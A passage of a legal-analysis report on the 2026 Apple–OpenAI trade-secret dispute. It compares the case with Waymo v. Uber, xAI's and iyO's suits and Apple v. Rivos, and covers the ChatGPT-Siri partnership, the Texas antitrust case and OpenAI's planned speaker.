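| iyO v. OpenAI | 9 June 2025 | OpenAI copied iyO's name. From March 2026, also that Tang Tan obtained its designs. | June 2025 and April 2026: OpenAI may not use the name "io". | Denied wrongdoing and gave up the name. | Settlement in principle on 27 July 2026, after more than 13 months. Terms not public. |

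### Waymo and the 14,000 files

Waymo, the self-driving car company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, accused its former engineer Anthony Levandowski of downloading files before he left to found a startup. Uber bought the startup less than a year later, according to KQED.

In May 2017 Judge William Alsup found that Uber probably knew, or should have known, that Levandowski still had Waymo's files. He ordered Uber to return them and to keep Levandowski away from its work on lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. But he let Uber's self-driving program continue. Uber fired Levandowski later that month.

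Uber maintained that it had never used the files. According to IPWatchdog's *Uber settles trade secret case with Waymo for $245 million* (2018), the trade secrets lawyer James Pooley thought Uber made an impressive case at the injunction hearing that none of the files had reached the company. The article suggests that Uber settled anyway because of conversations Levandowski might have had. Apple could face the same problem with Employee X, even if a search of its servers finds none of OpenAI's files.

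Waymo and Uber settled as the fifth day of their trial was about to begin (Korosec, 2018, *Uber Settles Trade Secrets Lawsuit With Alphabet’s Waymo Unit*). Waymo had listed more than 100 claims of trade secret violations but presented only eight at trial, according to Futurism's *A $245 Million Settlement Has Brought the Waymo v. Uber Legal Battle*. Apple will probably have to narrow its five broad categories in a similar way, since a jury can't compare hundreds of designs with what was already public.

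Waymo received 0.34 percent of Uber, which investors then valued at $72 billion. KQED's source at Uber said Waymo had earlier wanted $1 billion in cash to settle, and SiliconANGLE's *Uber and Waymo trade theft battle ends in surprise $245M settlement* (2018) puts Alphabet's original demand at $1.86 billion. DW's *Uber and Waymo settle dispute* (2018) reported that Uber also agreed to keep Waymo's confidential information out of its hardware and software. Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, still said he did not believe any of Waymo's secrets had reached Uber.

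After the settlement, arbitrators ordered Levandowski to pay Google $179 million over the way he had left to start a rival business. In 2020 he pleaded guilty to stealing one trade secret, and a judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison, but President Trump pardoned him before he served any of it. A settlement between Apple and OpenAI would likewise not stop prosecutors from investigating Liu or Employee X.

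Waymo had better evidence of what Uber knew than Apple has made public about what OpenAI knew. Before Uber bought Levandowski's company, investigators hired for the deal reported that he still had Google files, and Waymo obtained their report during the lawsuit. OpenAI may have ordered a similar check before it bought io from Tan and his co-founders, and if it did, Apple will want to see the results.

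### Hiring a rival's staff

Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, had much weaker evidence about the company it sued. Its complaint accused OpenAI of hiring the engineers Xuechen Li and Jimmy Fraiture and an unnamed finance executive to get its secrets, according to Brittain, in *Musk's xAI accuses rival OpenAI of stealing trade secrets*. The alleged secrets included source code and xAI's methods for launching data centers quickly. (xAI also brought a separate antitrust suit against Apple and OpenAI. It resolved its claims against Apple in September 2026, while those against OpenAI continue, according to Katz (2026), in *Elon Musk’s X, SpaceXAI Resolve Apple Antitrust Claims*.)

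Judge Rita Lin dismissed xAI's trade-secret suit against OpenAI in February 2026 but let xAI try again. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026) reported that she wrote that xAI "does not point to any misconduct by OpenAI" and instead pointed to eight employees who had left for OpenAI at around the same time. Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses xAI Trade-Secrets Suit Against Rival OpenAI for Now* (2026) reported that xAI had not alleged facts showing that OpenAI induced them to steal anything or that they used stolen secrets at OpenAI.

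xAI then asked for six months to investigate. Lin refused, saying it should have investigated the facts properly before it sued, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026).

The new complaint focused on a presentation Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him, as Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk’s xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026) explains. Lin did not think this was enough either, and in June she dismissed the case without letting xAI amend its complaint again. Later news reports mention no appeal.

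OpenAI tried the same approach against Apple. In its last brief on the motion to dismiss, quoted by 9to5Mac, it complained that Apple had turned downloads before an interview into "assumed disclosure during the interview". That is a fair criticism of some of Apple's interview allegations. But Apple's complaint is more direct than xAI's was on inducement, where Apple cites Tan's alleged questions to candidates, and on use, where it cites Liu's alleged circuit simulation.

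Because Lin dismissed the case so early, xAI never had to prove that OpenAI's models contained anything OpenAI had stolen. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* calls this question one of the hardest in such cases. Comparing two circuit boards is easier than finding the influence of a few copied files in a trained model, so Apple and OpenAI may find it somewhat easier to prove use than xAI would have.

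Apple ran into a similar obstacle when it sued Rivos, a startup designing chips to compete with Apple's. Rivos had hired more than 40 Apple employees, and Apple said at least two of them had taken "gigabytes" of specifications and design files, according to MacRumors' *Apple to Settle Trade Secret Lawsuit With SoC Startup Rivos* (2024). In August 2023 Judge Davila, who now has the OpenAI case, dismissed Apple's trade secret claim against Rivos but let Apple revise it.

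Proskauer's *Trade Secret Wars Continue With Tech Companies Battling For Talent* (2024) notes that the court treated employees who transferred confidential information shortly before joining Rivos differently from those who merely still had some. The law firm also thinks Rivos benefited from having reminded new hires not to keep such information. OpenAI says Tan gives his team similar instructions. Those instructions would protect OpenAI less if a jury believed he also asked candidates to bring confidential parts.

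Apple could now cite the Rivos ruling if it moves to dismiss OpenAI's claim about Employee X. OpenAI would answer that, unlike Apple in the Rivos case, it has alleged that the new employer asked for and received the information.

### Rivos's and Williams's complaints about Apple

Later in 2023 Rivos countersued, joined by six former Apple employees whom Apple had also sued. It accused Apple of restricting employees' ability to work elsewhere and of using anticompetitive measures to hold back startups, according to Slashdot's *Apple Is Settling Chip Secrets Theft Case Against Startup Rivos, Former Employees*. OpenAI makes much the same complaint when it claims that Apple traps employees.

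The six employees and Apple soon dropped their claims against each other, and the employees promised not to access, use or disclose Apple's trade secrets. Apple and Rivos then reached an agreement in February 2024. No reported ruling decided whether Apple's employment terms were lawful, so OpenAI can't cite the Rivos case as precedent for its own claim. The counterclaims may have given Apple a reason to compromise, but Rivos had also just persuaded the court to dismiss Apple's main claim against it, and no public evidence shows how much each mattered.

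OpenAI countersued from a weaker position than Rivos did, given Davila's remarks at the October hearing. But OpenAI has a claim about suppliers and a trade secret claim of its own, neither of which appears in reports of the Rivos countersuit. It can also afford a longer lawsuit than Rivos, a startup that had not yet sold a chip.

Gerard Williams III, who had led the development of several iPhone processors, left Apple in 2019 and co-founded the chip company Nuvia. Apple sued him for breach of contract and, AppleInsider reports, accused him of using his years of access to Apple's information to start Nuvia. Williams replied that Apple had tried to stop Nuvia from hiring Apple's engineers while Apple was recruiting Nuvia's, according to Bloomberg Law's *Apple Drops Suit Against Ex-Chip Exec Williams Who Started Nuvia* (2023).

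Williams also accused Apple of spying on his text messages, according to Engadget's *Apple drops lawsuit against former exec who accused company of spying*. In January 2020 a state judge, Mark Pierce, rejected his request to dismiss the suit on that ground, because nothing in Apple's complaint showed that the company had eavesdropped on or recorded a confidential conversation. The judge also rejected his argument that California's protection of employee mobility entitled him to build a competing business on Apple's time and with its resources.

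Liu's objection to the way Apple got his messages resembles Williams's, and Pierce's ruling counts slightly against it. But Pierce considered only Apple's complaint, not forensic evidence, and a state trial judge's ruling does not bind Davila. The mobility ruling has even less bearing on Liu, since Apple mainly accuses him of what he did after he left.

Apple dropped the Williams case in the year it was due to go to trial. It may have doubted its evidence or decided that winning was no longer worth the expense. The pending suit had not stopped Qualcomm from buying Nuvia in 2021.

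### iyO, Tang Tan and the "io" name

iyO, a startup that designs an ear-worn computer controlled by voice, sued OpenAI and io a few weeks after OpenAI announced that it was buying io. Judge Thompson issued her restraining order against the "io" name within eleven days, and the Ninth Circuit upheld it that December.

Thompson based her April 2026 injunction mainly on reverse confusion, in which a small company's customers come to believe they are dealing with a more famous one. The two names sound identical. A survey by iyO's expert found net confusion of 24 percent after subtracting the control group's result, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026). OpenAI objected that the survey left out OpenAI's name and logo, and that more than 35 percent of the respondents lived in households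 earning under $50,000, which made them unlikely buyers of a $999 device. Thompson accepted that the sample might be flawed but gave the survey some weight, partly because OpenAI had not offered one of its own.

OpenAI had argued that an injunction was unnecessary because it had decided in February not to use the name. Thompson was not persuaded, and at the hearing she called it a "red flag" that the commitment seemed to last only until January 2027, Bloomberg Law reported. iyO had also found that a company called Weynorth Limited had filed eight trademark applications for similar marks, and OpenAI had not told iyO whether it was connected to the company.

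OpenAI agreed in October to let Davila turn its promise to Apple into a court order. It may have done so partly because another judge in the same district had refused six months earlier to rely on OpenAI's word alone.

The trade secret claims came later and are closer to Apple's. In March 2026 iyO added Tan and OpenAI OpCo, an OpenAI operating company, as defendants. MacTech, which follows iyO's account closely, describes the alleged sequence:

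- In May 2024 Tan pre-ordered iyO's device, and nine days later he contacted Dan Sargent, who led its design and manufacturing, to arrange a dinner.
- In the days before the dinner in June, Sargent downloaded 33 secret files. He exported 17 computer-aided design files into formats iyO did not use, and gave them meaningless names.
- iyO says Sargent has since admitted that he brought prototypes to show Tan.

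According to the amended complaint, quoted by 9to5Mac, all this sped up io's product development "by nearly a decade". That figure is hard to take seriously because io had not yet sold anything.

Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called iyO's original suit "silly, disappointing and wrong", and that other executives told the court that iyO's product had not worked properly in a demonstration. If the device worked that badly, io had less reason to want the design, although engineers can still learn from a failed prototype.

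iyO also sued Sargent in state court in July 2025. By then he had left iyO and was working for Apple, according to NewsNation's *AI device startup that sued OpenAI and Jony Ive*.

Thompson never ruled on the trade secret claims. She was due to hear OpenAI's request to strike or dismiss them on 28 July 2026, but paused the case the day before because the parties had reached a settlement in principle. 9to5Mac's *iyO’s trademark lawsuit against OpenAI and Jony Ive paused over settlement talks* (2026) reports that she gave the parties until 6 August to ask for dismissal or report on their progress. No later report confirms that the case has formally ended. If it has, the preliminary injunction ended with it, and any lasting limit on the "io" name would have to come from the settlement.

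The settlement came 17 days after Apple sued. OpenAI may have wanted to avoid defending Tan against two sets of accusations at once, though neither side has given a reason.

Apple would like a jury to hear about the dinner because iyO's allegation that an employee brought prototypes to Tan resembles Apple's own allegation that candidates brought parts to interviews. Federal evidence rules bar Apple from using one alleged wrong to suggest that Tan is the kind of person who commits others, but they allow such evidence to show intent or a plan. Apple would still have to prove what happened at the dinner, and the obvious witness is Sargent, whom Apple had hired by 2025.

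### When and why companies settle

In a filing quoted by AppleInsider's *Apple agrees to settle with Rivos in chip trade secret theft lawsuit*, Apple and Rivos told the court that their agreement provided for "remediation of Apple confidential information based on a forensic examination of Rivos systems". This meant that experts would look for Apple's information and Rivos would remove what they found. Uber's promise about its hardware and software had a similar purpose.

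Apple already has part of this under the October order, including inspections of employees' devices. The main issues left for a settlement would be a search of OpenAI's own systems, money, and the counterclaims. If Employee X did bring files to Apple, OpenAI will want an inspection too, and the two companies could agree to search for each other's documents under the same rules.

A trial can also push companies to settle. Uber settled with Waymo after four days of testimony, before Levandowski was due to take the stand. Uber was planning to go public the following year, which gave it a reason to remove a large legal risk. OpenAI is also preparing to go public and has a similar reason to settle. But Waymo's parent owned part of Uber and could gain from its success, while Apple has no reported stake in OpenAI and sees OpenAI's devices as competition.

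In July 2026 the Ninth Circuit overturned a $40 million trade secret verdict that Comet Technologies had won against XP Power more than four years earlier, and ordered a new trial. According to Law360's *9th Circ. Erases Comet's $40M Trade Secret Verdict*, the jury had been wrongly told that XP Power had to prove the claimed secrets could have been lawfully discovered or reverse-engineered. The decision binds Davila and will make it harder for Apple to prove its claims about circuit designs and for OpenAI to prove its claims about device plans.

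Three of these five cases ended in a settlement or an agreement to settle, but the sample is too unrepresentative to suggest that Apple and OpenAI have a 60 percent chance of settling. The cases are famous partly because the companies are, and many disputes end with a lawyer's letter that is never made public. A better starting point is that only about one in a hundred federal civil cases reaches trial, although that figure includes many small cases in which neither side could afford a trial, and Apple and OpenAI both can.

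## ChatGPT on the iPhone while the companies are in court

In September 2026, two months after suing OpenAI, Apple was still building ChatGPT into iOS 27, the current iPhone software. The companies are also in dispute over this partnership, but no report shows either of them asking the San Jose court to rule on it. In a separate case in Texas, Elon Musk's companies are suing OpenAI over ChatGPT's place on the iPhone.

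### What the 2024 partnership does

Apple added ChatGPT to Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features, in December 2024. ChatGPT mainly handles requests that Siri, Apple's voice assistant, can't. For example, if someone photographs the inside of her fridge and asks Siri for a dinner menu, Siri offers to pass the request to ChatGPT. If she agrees, her question and photo go to OpenAI, and Siri shows her the reply. ChatGPT also works in Image Playground, which generates pictures, and in Visual Intelligence, which answers questions about what the camera sees, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reportedly mulls taking Apple to court over ChatGPT’s Siri integration* (2026).

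iPhone users don't need a ChatGPT account to use the feature. When Apple announced it, the company said that OpenAI would not store requests from people without an account, and that Apple would hide their IP addresses. Users who want their paid ChatGPT features can link their accounts. *OpenAI mocks Musk’s math in suit over iPhone/ChatGPT integration* reports that OpenAI has told the Texas court it can train its models on a user's requests only if the user links an account.

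Neither company paid the other for the deal, according to SiliconANGLE, citing Bloomberg. Apple got a well-known chatbot and takes a cut of any new ChatGPT subscriptions sold through its devices. OpenAI got access to Apple's users and hoped they would bring in "billions of dollars per year" in subscriptions.

No public report gives the contract's length. OpenAI asked for two years of exclusivity and Apple refused, according to court documents described in InternetUA's *OpenAI визнала слабкий попит на ChatGPT в інтеграції із Siri* (2026). The contract they signed lets Apple add competing products.

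### How the partnership soured

OpenAI said in a Texas court filing, made public on 23 September 2026, that it had expected the partnership to bring a "halo effect" from Apple's brand and many new subscribers. A month after the launch, it decided the feature was off to a slow start and cut its forecast of weekly users, according to a Financial Times report relayed by 凤凰网's *关系是这样破裂的？* (2026). By the summer of 2025 the integration was "dramatically underperforming", as quoted in TechRadar's *‘Apple Intelligence saw minimal usage’*.

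OpenAI has a reason to play down the feature in the Texas lawsuit, because Musk's companies say it gave OpenAI an unfair advantage. But OpenAI says it cut the forecast in January 2025, seven months before Musk's companies sued. If its internal records confirm that date, OpenAI was disappointed with the feature well before the lawsuit began.

In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had hired an outside law firm to consider its options, including a formal notice that Apple had breached the contract. "They haven't even made an honest effort," an unnamed OpenAI executive said of Apple. The New York Times, in a report carried by The Star, said OpenAI had also tried to rework the deal and had complained that some people had trouble finding the ChatGPT option in Siri. The Times suggested that the talk of legal action might be a negotiating tactic.

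Apple may not deserve all the blame for the low use. InternetUA describes a multi-step setup in which users must agree to send their requests to another company. Those steps put people off, but they also protect privacy. Anyone who already liked ChatGPT could also open its own app instead of going through Siri.

In January 2026, Apple said it would use Google's Gemini models and cloud services to power its AI products, including Siri. Gemini helps run Siri itself, while ChatGPT is a separate service to which Siri can send a request. The Gemini deal could still hurt OpenAI, because a more capable Siri would send fewer requests to ChatGPT.

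OpenAI's executives had worried that Apple would move quickly to find another AI partner, according to the September filing. But the executive who spoke to Bloomberg said that Apple's plans to allow other chatbots were not the reason OpenAI was considering legal action, because the partnership was never meant to be exclusive.

### Whether OpenAI is suing over the integration

According to JURIST, Apple's complaint treats the integration agreement as separate and does not challenge it. OpenAI's countersuit doesn't seem to challenge it either. Neither CBS News nor the reports Tsai collects mention the integration, and none of the three kinds of claim Faisal lists is for breach of contract. The filing could still mention the partnership as background, but a claim for billions of dollars in lost subscriptions would probably have made headlines.

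OpenAI can probably still sue over the Siri deal later. A defendant must raise related claims or lose them, but that rule probably doesn't apply here because the deal has little to do with Apple's claims about circuit boards and metal finishes.

But a contract claim might be hard to win. The same OpenAI executive recalled Apple saying that OpenAI needed to "take a leap of faith and trust us", which suggests Apple made few firm promises about promoting ChatGPT. Technology analyst Rob Enderle told SiliconANGLE that OpenAI would probably find it had little leverage under its contract.

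If California law governs the contract, OpenAI could argue that Apple broke an implied promise to act in good faith. Courts there read that promise into every contract, but they don't usually let it override the written terms. In Third Story Music v. Waits (1995), a state appeals court held that Warner had no implied duty to market Tom Waits's recordings under a contract that let it choose whether to do so. OpenAI would have a better claim if its contract specifies where ChatGPT must appear or how much effort Apple must make.

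Suing now could also complicate OpenAI's defense in Texas. To win damages from Apple, OpenAI would have to argue that Apple owed it a more prominent place for ChatGPT on the iPhone. Musk's lawyers could quote that argument to a jury as evidence that OpenAI wanted Apple to favor ChatGPT over other chatbots.

### ChatGPT in iOS 27

Apple's new Siri app in iOS 27 starts with Siri but lets users switch quickly to ChatGPT, according to *Siri AI app lets users easily switch between Siri and ChatGPT* (Mendes, 2026), which described the app in June, before its release. So Apple was adding a new way to reach ChatGPT about two weeks before it sued OpenAI.

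Reports before Apple's June developer conference said iOS 27 would let users add other chatbots, such as Anthropic's Claude. Apple did not announce this (Pritchard, 2026, *WWDC 2026 was Apple's AI renaissance*). In September a code analyst known as "pdfu" found unreleased tools in iOS 27 for adding chatbots. One, called Model Delegation, would let Claude appear in Siri the same way ChatGPT does, according to MacRumors' *Apple's Siri AI Can Be Swapped Out for Claude, ChatGPT, Code Shows* (2026). Another would let an app replace the model Siri uses on Apple's servers, but neither was open to the public in mid-September (Nicolas, 2026, *Siri-Unterbau*).

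The hidden code shows that Apple has prepared to offer a choice of chatbots, but not when or whether it will. Apple told the Texas court in October 2025 that it intended to work with other chatbots, according to MacRumors' *Apple Files Motion to Dismiss xAI Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Deal* (2025). No report describes either company announcing plans to remove ChatGPT from Siri.

The ChatGPT app is a separate product, which people download from Apple's App Store. It also runs on many older iPhones that can't use Apple Intelligence.

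| | ChatGPT in Siri | ChatGPT app | Gemini in Siri |
|---|---|---|---|
| How people use it | They turn it on and agree to send requests to OpenAI. | They download it and open it directly. | They use Siri as usual. |
| Which agreement covers it | The 2024 partnership | Apple's developer terms and App Store rules | Apple's agreement with Google |
| Whether competitors can do the same | Not publicly, as of September 2026 | Yes. Claude, Gemini and Grok all have apps. | Not publicly, as of September 2026 |

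If Apple removed ChatGPT from Siri, iPhone owners could still use the app and pay for subscriptions. If OpenAI is right that few people used the Siri feature, it would lose little. Removing the app from the App Store would hurt OpenAI far more, but there is no public evidence that Apple is considering this.

### The antitrust suit in Texas

Musk's companies X Corp and xAI (now SpaceXAI) sued Apple and OpenAI in federal court in Fort Worth in August 2025. The complaint, quoted by MacTech, said an exclusive deal had made ChatGPT the only chatbot integrated into the iPhone, giving OpenAI access to "billions of user prompts" that its competitors could not get. A chatbot company can use such prompts to improve its product, which attracts more users and brings in more prompts. The complaint also accused Apple of ranking competing chatbots lower in the App Store and dragging out its reviews of their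 apps.

xAI says it asked Apple to integrate Grok and Apple refused, according to MacRumors' *Apple and OpenAI Must Face xAI Lawsuit Over Siri Integration* (2025). Apple and OpenAI answered that their contract did not stop Apple from integrating other chatbots. Judge Mark Pittman let the case go ahead.

OpenAI has a good answer to the argument about prompts. Musk's companies cited an estimate of 1.5 billion Siri requests a day. ChatGPT could receive only those from people with recent iPhones who had turned the feature on, and OpenAI could train only on requests from linked accounts. OpenAI called the relevant number "a fraction of a fraction of a fraction" of the estimate. It also says its market share was falling at the time, as Google, Anthropic, Meta and Grok won users.

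Its answer on exclusivity is less complete. The contract may have allowed other chatbots, but almost two years after the launch, iPhone owners still could not choose another one in Siri. Musk's companies can use OpenAI's request for two years of exclusivity to show what OpenAI wanted, and OpenAI can use Apple's refusal to show that it didn't get it.

When Apple sued OpenAI in July 2026, the two companies were still defending the Texas case together. They continued to do so for another nine weeks, until Musk's companies asked Pittman on 14 September to dismiss their claims against Apple but kept those against OpenAI (Constantin, 2026, *xAI dismisses its Apple claims, with no terms disclosed*). OpenAI now has to defend its partnership with Apple alone.

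OpenAI filed an emergency motion the next day to see the settlement, arguing that its terms might undermine the remaining claims, according to Law360's *OpenAI Wants To See Details Of SpaceXAI's Deal With Apple*. If Apple had agreed to put Grok in Siri, for example, OpenAI could argue that the 2024 contract had never shut Grok out. The court refused because it found the settlement irrelevant to the case against OpenAI, according to Law360's *OpenAI Can't See SpaceXAI, Apple Antitrust Settlement Terms*.

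Apple's exit could also leave OpenAI owing more. Companies that conspire to break antitrust law are each liable for all the damages, and the Supreme Court held in Texas Industries v. Radcliff Materials (1981) that one cannot make the others pay a share. If a jury found that Apple and OpenAI had conspired and caused $1 billion in harm, the law would triple this to $3 billion, and OpenAI would owe all of it except what Apple had already paid to settle. If the jury instead found that OpenAI had broken the law by itself, these rules would not change what it owed.

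OpenAI will also need evidence from Apple, for example about why Apple turned xAI down. It can subpoena Apple, but it can no longer expect much voluntary help from a company that is suing it.

The jury trial over OpenAI's deal with Apple is due to start in March 2027, about four months before the trade secrets trial. OpenAI's lead trial lawyer will be Gary Bornstein, who also leads Epic Games' case against Apple over the App Store, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI与马斯克年内第二次庭审交锋* (2026).

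### What could end or change the integration

Apple and OpenAI could end the partnership themselves, by agreement or under the contract's terms. Both have reasons to keep it for now. Apple pays nothing for ChatGPT, and removing it during the lawsuit would help OpenAI argue that Apple uses its size to hold back competitors. OpenAI gets some users from the feature, though far fewer than it wanted. Apple seems more likely to add other chatbots alongside ChatGPT than to remove it, since it has already written much of the code needed to add them.

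If OpenAI loses in Texas, it could face a court order as well as damages. Musk's companies want the court to stop what they call an "anticompetitive scheme". Pittman would have difficulty ordering Apple to integrate Grok now that they have dropped their claims against Apple. He could bar OpenAI from seeking or enforcing exclusive terms, but that would change little if the contract has none.

The EU's Digital Markets Act lets the European Commission impose special rules on the largest virtual assistants, which could include requiring Apple to open Siri to competitors. Constantin notes that the Commission has not yet applied the rules to any assistant. European broadcasters asked it in March 2026 to include Siri, but the Commission reviewed the law the next month and found no need for changes.

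The trade secrets case can't directly end the integration. Judge Davila has no reason to cancel a contract that neither side has challenged, and he could not order Apple to promote ChatGPT even if OpenAI won its counterclaims.

His October order against using Apple's confidential information could cover the unpublished technical details that OpenAI's engineers presumably need from Apple to keep ChatGPT working in Siri. Apple is unlikely to object to their using what it gives them for that purpose, and no report suggests that it has objected.

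A settlement could cover more than a verdict, because the companies can bargain over anything. OpenAI could make a more prominent place in Siri one of its conditions for dropping its counterclaims. Apple could ask OpenAI to give up any claim that Apple broke the 2024 contract.

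## OpenAI's planned devices and what the case could do to them

OpenAI is building its own devices partly to depend less on the iPhone to reach people. Anshel Sag, an analyst at Moor Insights & Strategy, said in Forlini and Herrera's *Sam Altman and Jony Ive formed a dream team to reinvent hardware* (2026) that hardware "gives them more control over the user experience". The first consumer device is reportedly a screenless speaker that could go on sale a few months before the trial, though OpenAI has confirmed much less than this.

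### What OpenAI has said

In January 2026, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, said the company was "on track" to unveil its first device in the second half of the year. He called that timing "most likely" and didn't promise that the device would go on sale in 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI aims to debut first device in 2026* (2026).

In February, OpenAI vice president Peter Welinder told the court in the iyO trademark case that the company would not ship the device before the end of February 2027. OpenAI had originally aimed to ship by the end of 2026 and had not yet made any packaging or marketing materials, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI's Jony Ive-Designed Device Delayed to 2027* (2026). heise's *OpenAI's AI gadget will arrive in 2027* reports that Tan had told the same court that the device would be neither in-ear nor wearable.

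Welinder's launch date is the most reliable public one, because a company that misleads a judge can face penalties. But it is only the earliest possible date, and a distant launch helped OpenAI argue that iyO did not need an injunction.

After Apple sued, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in an interview that the company was working on a "family of devices" that was "coming soon". He gave no date, according to Gangwar's *Not just one* (2026).

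### What the press has reported

Most of the detail comes from unnamed sources. In July Bloomberg described a portable speaker with a camera, other sensors and a rechargeable battery. It has mechanical parts that move by themselves, which are meant to make it seem alive. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s first Jony Ive device is a screen-free speaker*, relays that description and adds that OpenAI calls the product a computer, not a speaker. (OpenAI's first hardware to reach customers was a keypad for programmers, which it made with the keyboard company Work Louder. No report connects the keypad to Apple's claims.)

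Bloomberg later reported that the speaker is shaped like a doughnut, is about the size of a puck and will cost more than $300, according to Free Press Journal's *What Is OpenAI's First-Ever Hardware Device?*. In July, 凤凰网 had put the price at $200 to $300. The body is mainly metal, according to Astro Awani's *OpenAI teruskan pembangunan peranti AI walaupun disaman Apple* (2026). That makes Apple's accusation about its metal-finishing process more relevant to the product, though no report says that the speaker uses the disputed finish.

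The reports on later products are less consistent. In February The Information wrote that OpenAI was developing a smart lamp and considering glasses, according to MacRumors' *Jony Ive's First OpenAI Device Will Be Smart Speaker With Camera* (2026). The supply-chain analyst Ming-Chi Kuo expects OpenAI to make a phone that uses AI agents in place of apps. 凤凰网 reported that OpenAI had moved up the phone's mass production to the first half of 2027. That schedule would be very fast, since OpenAI had not yet sold a speaker. Bloomberg described an iPhone-style device only as the eventual goal.

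### How the case could delay or change a product

The table separates what had reportedly happened by early December 2026 from what could still happen.

| Route | Reported so far | Possible |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on techniques | OpenAI consented in October to an order against using Apple's confidential information. No report says it has given up a technique as a result. | The court names a process, such as a metal finish, that OpenAI may not use. |
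| Redesign | None | OpenAI has to replace parts or processes that rely on Apple's secrets. |
| Moving engineers off certain work | None | OpenAI reassigns people, or a judge orders it to. |
| Device searches and depositions | The court has ordered both. | Apple wins a wider search of OpenAI's own systems. |
| Cautious suppliers | OpenAI alleges that suppliers dropped, moved or hid its work. | More suppliers refuse OpenAI's next products. |
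| Harder recruiting | Apple has raised retention bonuses. | Fewer Apple engineers apply or accept offers. |

A redesign would probably cause the longest delay. A source told Forlini and Herrera in July that OpenAI had finalized the first device's design. A company can start ordering production tools once a design is final, but later changes then cost more. If OpenAI had to change the finish, for example, it might need a new supplier. It would also have to repeat some tests, especially on a device with moving parts, because a coating's thickness affects how parts fit together.

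Losing engineers could be almost as disruptive, depending on who they were. OpenAI's hardware group has more than 400 employees and could spare Liu more easily than Tan, who runs it. A judge could bar a particular person from certain work, as happened with Levandowski at Uber, but only on evidence of threatened misuse.

OpenAI couldn't get around such an order by giving the work to Ive. He is not an OpenAI employee, and his firm, LoveFrom, designs the devices as an outside company. But under the federal rules an injunction also binds anyone who knows about it and works with the defendant to violate it.

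Caution inside OpenAI could delay a speaker more than depositions would. According to MacRumors' *Apple's OpenAI Lawsuit Threatens iPhone Rival Plans* (2026), Bloomberg's Mark Gurman predicted that legal reviews, compliance training and tighter controls would take engineers away from development. He also expected managers to avoid technical questions that might touch on Apple's secrets. A manager who can't ask why a new colleague prefers one battery to another will make slower and perhaps worse decisions. Depositions alone shouldn't delay a speaker, because the federal rules normally limit each one to seven hours in a single day, although preparing for it takes longer.

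Gurman argued that the suit was already hurting recruitment, because even interviewing at OpenAI might draw the attention of Apple's security team to an engineer. That is plausible, but he gave no figures for rejected offers. Apple's bonuses are weak evidence of this, since Apple had reason to pay them anyway after losing so many iPhone designers that it had to rebuild parts of the team.

OpenAI also blames Apple's contracts. According to Constantin, OpenAI says in the countersuit that these contracts stop former employees from hiring away Apple staff for a year. If so, the restriction matters most for people who have just left Apple and still know what their former colleagues are good at.

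### The launch and the trial

| Date | Event | Source of the date |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | End of the half-year in which OpenAI planned to unveil its first device | OpenAI executive |
| 28 February 2027 | Earliest time for the first deliveries | OpenAI's court filing |
| Early 2027 | Speaker goes on sale | Press reports |
| First half of 2027 | Phone enters mass production | Press reports |
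| 19 July 2027 | Trial begins | Judge Davila |

Three days after Apple sued, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI still planned to unveil its first product in 2026 and release it in 2027 (Mendes, 2026, *OpenAI hardware timeline unchanged after Apple lawsuit*). The late-November reports of the countersuit don't mention an unveiling. If OpenAI doesn't unveil the product by the end of the year, Apple's suit won't necessarily be the cause, because OpenAI had already postponed the first deliveries five months before Apple sued.

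The trial begins about twenty weeks after the end of February, so a speaker that went on sale in March could be sold for more than four months before a jury heard any evidence. But if the launch were delayed by another five months, OpenAI would be introducing its first major device while Tan was preparing to testify about how he hired the team that built it.

If Apple learns that the speaker uses its secrets, it can act before the trial. It could ask Davila to hold OpenAI in contempt of the October order, or request a new injunction covering the speaker. It would have a better case for urgency than it had in August, because some secrets would be lost for good once customers could take the device apart. The inspections of employees' devices might give Apple the evidence it needs before the launch.

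### If the speaker ships before a verdict

If Apple won at trial, it could claim its own losses plus any profits OpenAI made from Apple's trade secrets that were not already counted in those losses. OpenAI would argue that most of the profit came from ChatGPT, the speaker's design or its own marketing.

Suppose OpenAI had sold 500,000 speakers at the reported price of $300 and made a profit of $40 on each, or $20 million in total. If the court attributed a tenth of that profit to a stolen finishing process, Apple would get $2 million. The court could award as much as $4 million more in exemplary damages for willful and malicious conduct. A royalty of 1 percent of sales, awarded instead of the $2 million, would be $1.5 million. All the assumptions except the price are invented, but the example shows why one finish on one speaker might not cost OpenAI much.

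Damages awards are much larger when the secrets matter more to the product. In Motorola v. Hytera (2024), the Seventh Circuit upheld $135.8 million in compensatory damages and $271.6 million in exemplary damages under the DTSA against Hytera, which had copied Motorola's two-way radio technology. The compensatory award was based on Hytera's profits, including those from sales outside the United States.

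OpenAI might also sell the speaker at a loss to attract ChatGPT subscribers. Apple could then ask for a royalty, or for the development costs that OpenAI avoided by using Apple's work. Recovering avoided costs is uncertain. In Syntel v. TriZetto (2023), the Second Circuit threw out an award of about $285 million for avoided costs, partly because an injunction had already stopped the defendant from using the secrets. Davila doesn't have to follow either court.

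A permanent injunction could hurt OpenAI more than these sums. If a component contained an Apple secret, Davila could stop OpenAI from selling speakers with that component until OpenAI replaced it. With a trial starting in late July, such an order could come just before the 2027 holiday season. In exceptional circumstances, the DTSA lets a judge allow continued use in return for a royalty. OpenAI might ask for that if Apple's secret were a small part of a popular product.

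Shipping the speaker would also limit OpenAI's own trade secret claim. Anyone could then photograph the device and measure its parts, so those details would no longer be secret. OpenAI could still seek damages for anything Apple gained by learning them in July 2026, and could still protect its manufacturing methods and plans for later products.

### What a win could give OpenAI

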